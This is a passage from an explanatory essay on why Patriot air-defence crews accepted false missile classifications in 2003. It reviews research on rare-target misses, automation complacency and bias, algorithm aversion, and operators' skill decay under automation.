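In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test with 20 young adults, who each looked for tools among pictures of toys, birds, fruit and clothing in 1,400 displays. Ten worked under the usual conditions, and they missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and after corrections they missed only 4% and 10%, respectively. So people had seen many of the missed tools, but only just after pressing "absent" out of habit. Haste is probably not the whole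 explanation, because in earlier work cited by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people who had to wait before answering still missed more of the rare targets.

In the largest synthesis of this research so far, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (July 2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

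The shift was about one standard deviation larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues explain that when targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Patriot training may have worked similarly. The courses did not cover misclassified tracks, so the label on a track in practice sessions was almost always correct, and soldiers were rarely wrong to believe it.

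Errors much rarer than 1% are even harder to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The study itself, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

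At these detection rates, making a machine ten times more reliable can barely reduce the number of errors that get past its supervisor. Suppose that a machine makes about 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and its supervisor catches 92% of them, so eight get through. Engineers then improve the machine until it makes only ten errors. The supervisor, who now hardly ever sees one, catches 27%, so seven get through. The figures come from a game about luggage and shouldn't be expected to fit a weapon exactly, but the pattern would hold wherever people catch a much smaller share of errors as errors become rare. With a brittle machine, the result could be worse, because the errors that remain after an upgrade are likely to be the ambiguous cases, which are also harder for a person to judge.

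Whether Patriot's errors count as rare is less clear, because they were extremely rare among all the flights in the war but common among the missile symbols on the screen. Some crews knew before the invasion that false missile symbols were common. Rarity therefore better explains why crews arrived in Kuwait unprepared for such errors than why a crew still believed one on 2 April.

An error also stays visible longer on a Patriot display than in the clock test. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance experiments, in which the signal is brief, with screening, in which an image stays up until the examiner moves on. A mislabelled track stays on the display too, but the operator cannot choose how long to study it.

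### Steady machines and busy people

The idea of automation complacency came out of aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

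After about 20 minutes, people whose routine performed at a constant level were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in performance. Some of the constant routines were unreliable, so the comparison shows the effect of steadiness more directly than that of quality. People seem to check more when a machine's performance keeps changing.

In the same experiment, participants who had nothing to do except monitor the system caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine was constant. The problem appeared only when they had other work, which boredom can't explain. A Patriot crew could suffer from both problems in one shift, losing attention in the quiet hours and neglecting checks in the busy minutes. The crew that shot down the Tornado was watching for ballistic missiles and sending its messages through a neighbouring battery when the false symbol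 appeared.

The researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling such results complacency. Someone with several jobs has to look away from each of them some of the time. Suppose a fault stays visible for 10 seconds, and someone dividing their attention in the best possible way would check that instrument every 30 seconds. That person would still miss two faults out of three. So a missed fault cannot show that someone monitored badly unless we also know how often they should have looked.

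In a simple model, checking a machine's output is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the check reveals an error, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the loss from spending time on the check and neglecting other work. A more reliable machine lowers p, so a sensible supervisor may check it less and miss a larger share of its errors. For a Patriot operator, L is very large because an error could kill friendly aircrew, which is a reason to check even a very good system. But if the track looks like a missile aimed at the operator's own position, c is also large, because the delay could kill the operator's own crew.

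*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this objection by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike the simple model, it found that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. It then compared data from an earlier experiment with this strategy. People who used constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, as complacency would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

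The objection doesn't change the finding that people with the steady machine missed more of its failures, because Parasuraman and his colleagues compared the groups with each other rather than with an ideal operator. The experiment doesn't show whether the operators were at fault, but an engineer who counts on them to catch what the machine misses has a problem either way. To call the Patriot crews complacent in the strict sense, one would need to know how often they opened the tab with a track's flight data, and how often a good operator with the same workload would have opened it.

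### Looking without understanding

An operator can look at a display often enough and still not understand the situation. The standard definition of situational awareness, which Hawley takes from the engineer Mica Endsley and her colleagues, separates perceiving things from comprehending them and predicting what they will do. A supervisor who sees every symbol on a display has done only the first of these.

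Automation can weaken the other two parts by changing how a supervisor gets information. Someone who tracks an aircraft by hand has to follow its speed, height and course, and so already knows its history when it is time to decide. In Hawley's description of supervisory control, the operator instead receives status information from a "machine intermediary", usually a computer. If the computer has reduced the history to one symbol, the operator must reconstruct it in whatever time is left. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Checking the display more often doesn't help if it shows the same wrong symbol each time.

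Looking without understanding is harder to demonstrate than a missed signal. Parasuraman and his colleagues measured detection scores, which are the same for someone who never looked and someone who looked but did not understand. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to find out during the task what people believe is happening, for example by freezing a simulation and asking them.

The F/A-18C shootdown fits this description well. The crew saw the track but misjudged what it was. If Hawley is right that the tactical director did not expect that his order would launch a missile, the director had also lost track of the state of his own system and so failed to predict what it would do. Manual gunners have less of this problem because the gun does nothing until they fire it, but a supervisor has to keep track of both the battle and the machine.

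The Tornado case fits less well, because missing data explains some of what Vane called a lack of cognizance. The crew had no data link, so it would have lacked the same outside information even if it had controlled everything by hand, although it might then have paid more attention to the track's speed and path.

### From volunteers to trained crews

Many of the people in these experiments were students or other young volunteers. Fleck and Mitroff recruited theirs around Duke University for $15 or course credit, and Becker and colleagues used undergraduates. A Patriot crew, by contrast, has months of training, works as a team and may die if it makes a mistake.

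Teichner complained in 1972 that most vigilance studies gave participants only a short orientation and one or two test sessions, although at least two studies had found that practice considerably reduced the number of missed signals. None of the available studies was really acceptable by his standards, and he had to relax them to have anything to compare. The National Academies chapter describes a later experiment in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, and their performance then did not decline during the watch.

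But Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers) in how much the rarity of targets shifted their judgement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also concludes that trained staff in both jobs are susceptible to this effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners, but these figures do not show how many of the misses were due to rarity.

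Some evidence suggests that rarity does not always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff mention a large study in which rarity had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. They note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while baggage screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag. If the extra time is what protects radiologists, a Patriot crew is more like the baggage screeners, because it has little time to judge a supposed missile.

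The wartime radar observers whose failures started the research are probably the best match for a Patriot crew. They were trained military operators watching radar for an enemy, and their attention declined in the field before anyone tested it in a laboratory. But they read raw echoes, with no computer to label them, so their case is evidence only about the vigilance decrement, not complacency. Applying the complacency findings from 40 people at a personal computer to an air defence battery requires much more extrapolation.

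Training also helps mainly with the tasks people have practised. In several experiments that the National Academies chapter reviews, people who first practised with frequent signals still detected more of them after the signals became rare. The Patriot crews had practised on missiles but hardly at all on false missile symbols, and they were quick to respond when a missile symbol appeared.

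## Why do operators accept a wrong classification?

The Patriot crews noticed the missile symbols at once and wrongly believed them. The Army Research Laboratory attributed this to automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output too much weight. It can lead to an omission error, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not report it, such as a real missile for which no symbol appeared. It can also lead to a commission error, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice. Both shootdowns in 2003 began with commission errors, because soldiers acted on the computer's wrong labels. Even if nobody on 2 April meant to fire, the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready because the staff believed there was a missile.

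### When the aid is wrong

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she and her colleagues also published in 1999. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a personal computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right.

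The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one person followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six, although the correct answer was on the same screen.

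The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those who did not. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The experiment counted every event equally. If a mistake on one of those 12 events had been more than 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the other 88, the students without the aid would have done better. A machine can therefore raise a crew's average score and still leave the crew worse off, if the errors it causes are serious enough.

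On average, these students thought the aid's instructions were correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed its wrong instructions. They did not have the "blind faith in technology" that the Army's board of inquiry blamed for the Patriot shootdowns.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe two explanations that researchers have offered: people save effort by relying on the machine's output instead of looking for themselves, or they overestimate what the machine can do. Skitka's results give some support to both. The students' low estimates of the aid's accuracy suggest that they were saving effort. But those who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility, made more errors, with correlations between about 0.4 and 0.7. The correlations in the report also suggest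 that the more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer of those instructions they followed, although the report's text gives the opposite interpretation.

Saving effort explains why people fail to check the machine's classification, but not why they follow it after seeing contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. Their clearest example of strong bias is a game, run by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Of the players who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% cooperated when they received advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

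### Pilots, doctors and pairs

Professionals also make commission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight simulation by Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues in which an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots who used it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Experience does not reliably help. In a later study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Wrong computer advice also made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced followed it most.

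A study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues, also described by Jovchevski and colleagues, found a much smaller effect. Twenty-eight experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 67 of 560 cases, they replaced their own estimate with the AI's. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse (about 7% of all cases). Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. If Patriot operators are similar, time pressure may not make them defer more often, but it could make them defer when the machine is badly wrong.

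A Patriot control station has two consoles, but a second person may not catch what the first accepts. Skitka tested 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. The second member of each pair helped monitor the displays while doing multiplication problems, to simulate a co-pilot's other work. On average the students followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference.

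Skitka had considered that a partner might notice more, but also that people tend to make less effort when they share a task. In one earlier experiment she cites, people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as people working alone. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, suggests that the computer may become another member of the group, to which the others can pass some of the responsibility. This hypothesis fits the correlation between feeling relieved of responsibility and making errors. It is also relevant to the night of 2 April, when two batteries and a command post shared the decision.

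### Simulated decisions to kill

None of these participants thought they were deciding whether someone would die. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make people feel that they were, using a simulated drone mission that began by reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked for about two-thirds of a second as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall which it had been. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before they had to choose whether to fire a missile.

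The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random, although its introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes. Their first answers were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58% of cases and reversed the implied decision about whether to kill in 62%. Their accuracy in those trials fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. People who had first seen civilians were less willing to switch than people who had first seen enemies, so the participants seem to have taken the consequences seriously.

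The experiment is good evidence that people will let an untested machine change a grave decision, but weaker evidence that they were foolish to do so. The task was hard, nobody learned whether earlier answers had been right, and people who switched had initially been less confident (49 out of 100) than people who held firm (66). Participants also switched more often if they considered the robot intelligent. An unsure person who assumes that a machine is competent has a reason to give weight to its answer, and these participants had no way to find out that the assumption was false. Holbrook and colleagues note that they did not design the task to model real military targeting.

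How much people rely on AI seems to depend on how much they know about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries about a simulated national security task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A crew that has had only a short course on a weapon may therefore be more prone to over-rely on it than a crew with no training or extensive training, though a survey about AI in general can't establish that for Patriot crews.

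Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Respondents identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely to follow mistaken advice from the algorithm and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

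Kahn and colleagues credit military education and exposure to AI for the cadets' results, but concede that they cannot prove it. Cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They also took part in May 2025, whereas Horowitz and Kahn had published the public's results by June 2023, so the cadets had about two more years to get used to chatbots and their mistakes. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and respondents faced no apparent missile threat. The Patriot crews had military training too, and it taught them, among other things, to trust the system, so if training does explain the cadets' results, its content probably matters more than its amount.

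### How often was a missile symbol wrong?

Whether a crew trusted the machine too much depends on how reliable it was. The two shootdowns amounted to one for every 20,500 coalition sorties, which is roughly a pilot's chance of a flight ending in a shootdown. They also made up 18% of US engagements, and that figure is a better guide for an operator who needs to know how likely a missile symbol is to be wrong.

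The mix of traffic connects the two figures. If a battery has a chance f of engaging each of N friendly flights and a chance h of engaging each of M enemy missiles, the share of engagements that hit friends is fN ÷ (fN + hM). With 41,000 flights, nine missiles, an f of one in 20,500 and an h of 1, that share is 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or 18%. To bring it down to 1% in the same traffic, f would have to fall to about one in 450,000, a 22-fold reduction. The Army had trained its crews for a war with many more enemy missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 instead of nine, the same f of one in 20,500 would have made only 0.2% of engagements wrongful.

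These figures are rough. The number of sorties is a poor measure of how often Patriot could have made a mistake, because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several. Measured against the Defense Science Board's millions of possible sightings, the error rate may have been far below one in 20,500. The shootdown on 2 April may also have begun with a false track. In that case the system misread only one aircraft in the war, and the other error depended more on interference between radars than on how many aircraft flew. A false track would not change the 18%, since the battery killed a friendly pilot either way, but that figure is based on only 11 engagements. By a standard statistical calculation, the underlying share could have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

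Most importantly, the 18% leaves out every false alarm on which a crew held fire. If Riggs was roughly right that there were hundreds of false missile tracks, most of the missile symbols that US crews saw were false, and the crews rejected nearly all of them. A general habit of obeying the machine is therefore a less convincing explanation for the two they accepted. It is more likely that those two looked more like real missiles than the rest, as the track on 2 April did to Echo's crew, or that the crew had less opportunity to doubt them.

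### What a human checker adds

A machine that raises alarms and a person who approves or vetoes them form a two-stage filter. Suppose a system raises 13 alarms, nine for real missiles and four false. The outcome depends on how well the operator tells the real alarms from the false ones.

| What the operator does (invented figures) | Wrongful shots, from 4 false alarms | Missiles let through, from 9 real ones |
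|---|---|---|
| Approves every alarm | 4 | 0 |
| Vetoes a tenth of the false alarms and no real ones | 3.6 | 0 |
| Vetoes half of the false alarms and no real ones | 2 | 0 |
| Vetoes half of all alarms at random | 2 | 4.5 |

An operator who vetoes half of the false alarms cuts the number of wrongful shots from four to two, which is 18% of the 11 engagements, as in 2003. An operator who vetoes only a tenth leaves an average of 3.6, so the battery is barely safer than one with no operator. Vetoing half of all engagements at random would prevent as many wrongful shots on average as the first operator does, but it would also let through half of the missiles. An operator is therefore useful to the extent that he vetoes false alarms more often than real missiles.

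To veto false alarms more often than real ones, an operator needs information beyond the machine's symbol. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on collision warnings for aircraft, researchers on warning systems, including Sorkin and Woods in 1985, have treated the person and the machine as two detectors working in parallel. Two detectors are better than one if they can make different mistakes. But an operator who sees only the machine's symbol sees the same thing whether the track is a missile or a Tornado jet. Being stricter or more lenient changes how often he vetoes, but he will still veto real and false alarms at the same rate, like the random operator in the table.

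Evidence that the machine has not already used changes this. In the invented example, nine of the 13 alarms are real, so an operator who knows nothing else should be 69% confident that an alarm is real. Suppose that he can also look at the track's speed, and that 90% of real missiles but only 20% of false alarms have a speed typical of missiles. If the speed is typical, he should expect 8.1 real missiles for every 0.8 false alarms, and his confidence should rise to 91%. If it is not, he should expect 0.9 real missiles for every 3.2 false alarms, and his confidence should fall to 22%, which means that the track is probably a friend.

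Checking a reading helps less if the computer has already taken it into account. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as hostile partly because the aircraft gave no IFF reply. A crew member who noticed the missing reply and felt surer that the track was hostile would have counted the same fact twice. The second battery's agreement on 2 April gave the same kind of false reassurance. A flight plan, a radio call or a picture from a different kind of radar would have provided useful independent evidence, but the Patriot crew tracking the Tornado had no easy way to get any of these.

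### Is it rational to defer?

If a machine is usually right and its operator knows little else, following it seems sensible. For a single alarm, let p be the chance that the missile is real, M the loss if a real one gets through, and A the loss from shooting down a friendly aircraft. Firing has the lower expected loss when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A. In the invented example p is 9/13, so firing is better whenever M is more than four-ninths of A. A crew that expected a chemical warhead to land on its own position would easily have concluded that M was that large. Such a crew could make the best choice on every alarm and still kill friendly airmen in four cases out of 13, so a wrongful shot alone does not prove that anyone was biased.

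Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that the pathologists who gave up their own estimates may simply have lacked confidence in them, and that deferring to a better judge is not a bias. They answer that deference should be judged by whether people's trust in a machine matches its real performance, not by how confident people feel. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant and accepts an AI's high-risk score, despite knowing that its data underrepresent people with irregular incomes. The AI's good general record doesn't remove this specific reason to doubt its score.

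The imagined case is persuasive, but the pathologists are a weaker example. When they deferred, 38 estimates got worse and 29 got better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have assumed the AI was about as good as they were, which was roughly true on those cases. Skitka's students are harder to defend, because they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, and they could easily have checked.

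The loan officer's mistake has a parallel in Kuwait. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles was good, and all nine missiles that US units correctly engaged in the war were ballistic. But the crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which usually comes from an aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft flew. p was probably far lower for that symbol than for the symbols that had earned the system its reputation. The crew could not have known on the third night of the war that the Iraqi air force would stay on the ground. Their commanders were better placed to estimate the threat and could have told crews to treat this symbol with more suspicion. The crew may have been reasonable to defer to the system as they had been taught, even if the Army was wrong to teach them that.

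The objection also ignores the option of waiting. Waiting could have helped the Tornado's crew only if the time available was the full minute given by the RAF Board, not the ten seconds or less given by Hawley. Cummings supports the shorter figure. She writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, but doesn't say which incident she means.

Whether these errors count as automation bias also depends on how much time the operators had. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the term only where contrary evidence was accessible, meaning that a person with the proper expertise could have recognised it through reasonable effort. They exclude cases in which an unreasonable workload kept the operator from recognising the evidence. They still count the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias, because the operators complied with the computer even though they had seen that some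 displays were incorrect. That is doubtful by their own definition, because knowing that some symbols are false is a reason to check but doesn't show that a particular symbol is false. On 2 April the interceptors launched before anyone could read the flight data, so the forward crew hardly had access to it. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have had time to look, if the RAF Board's estimate of one minute is correct. Hawley uses the term more broadly, for any unwarranted reliance on automation, and both crews fit that description more easily.

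### Distrusting a correct machine

People also reject machines that are right, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Research by Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it, even when it clearly outperforms them. In air defence, rejecting a correct warning can let a missile through. Echo's crew was right to ignore fifteen missile symbols on 3 April, but if one had been a real missile, the same distrust could have led to deaths.

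Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study of trust in military AI that found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when an attack might cause high collateral damage. This seems to contradict Holbrook and colleagues, whose participants let a robot change their minds about killing. The two results are compatible if people distrust a machine's advice to attack more than its advice to hold back, and Holbrook's participants were indeed more reluctant to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. A drone pilot far from the target risks little by holding back, but a Patriot crew that thinks a missile is coming could be killed if it does, so its caution about harming others conflicts with fear for its own safety.

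Kahn and colleagues offer the cruiser USS Vincennes as a case of fatal distrust. In 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Cummings describes the same event as a failure of display design. The crew believed that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing away. The screen did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to calculate this from readings taken at different times, in their heads, on paper or on a calculator. On Cummings's account, the computer held the right data but never gave the crew a clear answer that they could reject.

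## What happens to operators' skill when the machine does the work?

Even when the screen shows the right data, an operator can overrule a wrong label only if he knows how to read the data. Operators who track aircraft by hand learn this on the job, because they judge speed and course in every engagement. They get much less practice when they watch a computer do the tracking.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, that designers keep a human operator for the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that would have prepared him for them. The paper reports no experiment of its own, so its claims need checking against later evidence.

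### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator gets the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. By then something has probably gone wrong with the process itself, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

According to Bainbridge, an experienced plant operator who has only watched an automated process for a long time may control it like a novice. A skilled operator can move the process to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, while a novice overshoots the target in one direction and then the other. An operator who has lost this skill can't easily tell whether the plant is behaving oddly because of a fault or because of his own clumsy corrections, and putting those right adds to his work.

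The operator's knowledge suffers too. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace this. In 1983 many supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills". The next generation would not have those skills. Operators also needed to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, which is impossible for someone who has to take over at once.

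Bainbridge considered even monitoring an impossible task, which goes too far for a system like Patriot. She reasoned that the computer is used because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She also questioned why human judgement that was too poor to make those decisions should be good enough to reject them. But checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. An operator can notice that a supposed missile is flying at the speed of an aircraft without repeating the computer's calculations, although he must know to check its speed and have a moment to do so.

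Bainbridge pointed out an exception to her argument. Operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of practice during a normal day. The problem is therefore worst with machines that rarely need intervention, and she concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

Operators get less practice with hard cases as the machine improves. Suppose, for illustration, that one track in 1,000 needs human judgement and that an operator sees 50 tracks per shift. In 200 shifts he will handle ten hard cases. If engineers improve the machine so that only one track in 10,000 needs his judgement, he will handle one. If he then moves to another job, his replacement may start with no experience of hard cases.

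Operators may lack a skill because they lost it through disuse (skill decay), because they never acquired it, like Bainbridge's second generation, or because they trained hard for a different task. When a crew believes a false missile symbol, the mistake looks the same in all three cases. But a refresher course can restore only what someone once knew, and more practice at the wrong task may do harm.

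### How quickly unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who learned a task, went without practice and took another test. It measured the loss as d, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The loss grew from a d of −0.01 immediately after training to −1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person by then did worse than about 92% of people did at the end of training.

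People lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks that demand accuracy than at tasks that demand speed. Judging whether a track is a missile is a cognitive task that demands accuracy, so it belongs to the more vulnerable group in both comparisons. But people retained skill at natural tasks better than at artificial ones, which should help anyone doing a real job.

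The figure of −1.4 probably overstates the loss in most workplaces. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of only −0.38. For gaps of more than a day, losses ranged from −0.24 to −0.84 and showed no clear, steady increase with time.

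Overlearning, which means continuing to practice a task after first getting it right, seems to be the best protection against forgetting a skill. Someone who stops training on reaching the minimum standard lacks this protection. Arthur and colleagues cite an experiment on taking apart and reassembling a machine gun, in which the more people had overlearned the task, the less of it they forgot.

All these studies concern people who stopped doing a task altogether, but a supervisor still watches the machine do it and sometimes takes over. Research on airline pilots comes closer to showing whether watching is enough to preserve a skill.

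*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

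Casner's team put 16 working airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, into a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, by hand with a display that told them how to move the controls, and by hand with neither aid. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with neither aid. On the arrival part of the flight, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in one of 48 cases with the autopilot and in five of 48 in each manual condition. They missed assigned speeds four times with the autopilot, and eleven and seven times by hand. None of these differences was statistically significant, although a test with 16 pilots could easily miss a real one. Casner's team concluded that the pilots' hand skills had mostly survived, with some signs of rust.

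Pilots made more frequent and more serious mistakes on the thinking tasks than on the handling ones. They had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight computer, and to notice instrument failures after the experimenters had secretly switched off the automatic warnings. In one failure, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong in a consistent way, so comparing the readings would not expose the error. The two Patriot batteries that agreed about a false missile on 2 April 2003 had a similar problem.

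About every two minutes, the experimenters also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when using the autopilot, 12% when flying by hand with the guidance display, and 7% when flying with neither aid. Their performance on the cognitive tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was on. Casner's team suggested that pilots who closely follow what the computer is doing may keep their cognitive skills, while those who leave the work to it may not.

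These results support only half of Bainbridge's argument. She expected physical skills, especially fine timing, to deteriorate, but in these pilots they held up fairly well. Her worry that operators would lose knowledge and the ability to diagnose problems has better support, and this is the half that matters for air defence because the operator has nothing to steer.

### Which studies can show cause

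When an experimenter trains people to a known level, keeps them from practising and then tests them again, any decline is probably due to the lack of practice. Such a study can show that people lose skill when they don't practise, but not that supervising a machine causes the same loss.

Casner and colleagues decided how much automation each pilot used during the session, so it is reasonable to conclude that the automation let the pilots' minds wander. But they did not assign pilots to years of automated or manual flying, and they had no earlier scores to compare with the new ones. Their evidence that the pilots had once been good at navigating by beacon was the pilots' own recollection of their training. Mind wandering was linked to poor navigation, but poor navigation could have caused the wandering, or both could reflect how conscientious a pilot is.

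An experimenter could show that supervision itself erodes skill only by training operators to the same standard, randomly assigning them to manual or supervisory work for some months, and then testing them all without the machine. Showing that automation stops people learning would require randomly assigning beginners in the same way. The evidence on Patriot comes from interviews, observation and inquiry documents. It can show what the Army taught and whom it put at the consoles, but not how other crews would have acted on the same night.

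### Did Patriot crews forget?

The most direct claim of skill decay comes from a briefing that an Army lessons-learned centre prepared after the invasion of Iraq, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. According to the briefing, the Army had trained the officers who approve Patriot's targets to focus mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed for situational awareness "have atrophied". The centre stressed that these officers also had to keep track of every friendly and enemy aircraft.

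The officers in the control stations in 2003 were mostly junior, and few of them can have been doing the same job during the Gulf War in 1991. "Atrophied" suggests that they lost a skill they once had, but it is more likely that experienced people left and the courses stopped passing on what they had known. In that case, the air defence branch as a whole lost a skill that individual lieutenants had never learned. Government Executive mentions no test scores from 1991 or 2003 that could settle the matter.

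This loss was only partly due to automation. Crews who had fought ballistic missiles by hand for 12 years, and practised nothing else, would also have been out of practice with aircraft.

Hawley adds that after the Gulf War the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. He gives no figures for either change, and he attributes both to overconfidence, since the Army had come home from the war "very full of itself" about Patriot.

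### Eight months to qualify

Better figures exist for how long it took to qualify on Patriot, but they date from about 2005. For *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) asked people who knew the system for estimates and compared these with figures for two similar jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify | How people prepared |
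|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | about 8 months | 4 months of Patriot courses, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | about 9 months | a 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot officer | at least 31 months | courses alternating with work in a unit, first in the enlisted operator's role |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28–40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2–3 years as an apprentice |

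An enlisted American operator spent less than ten weeks of his course learning to fight an air battle. Hawley and colleagues contrast this with research showing that entry-level expertise in a complex job takes at least about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work.

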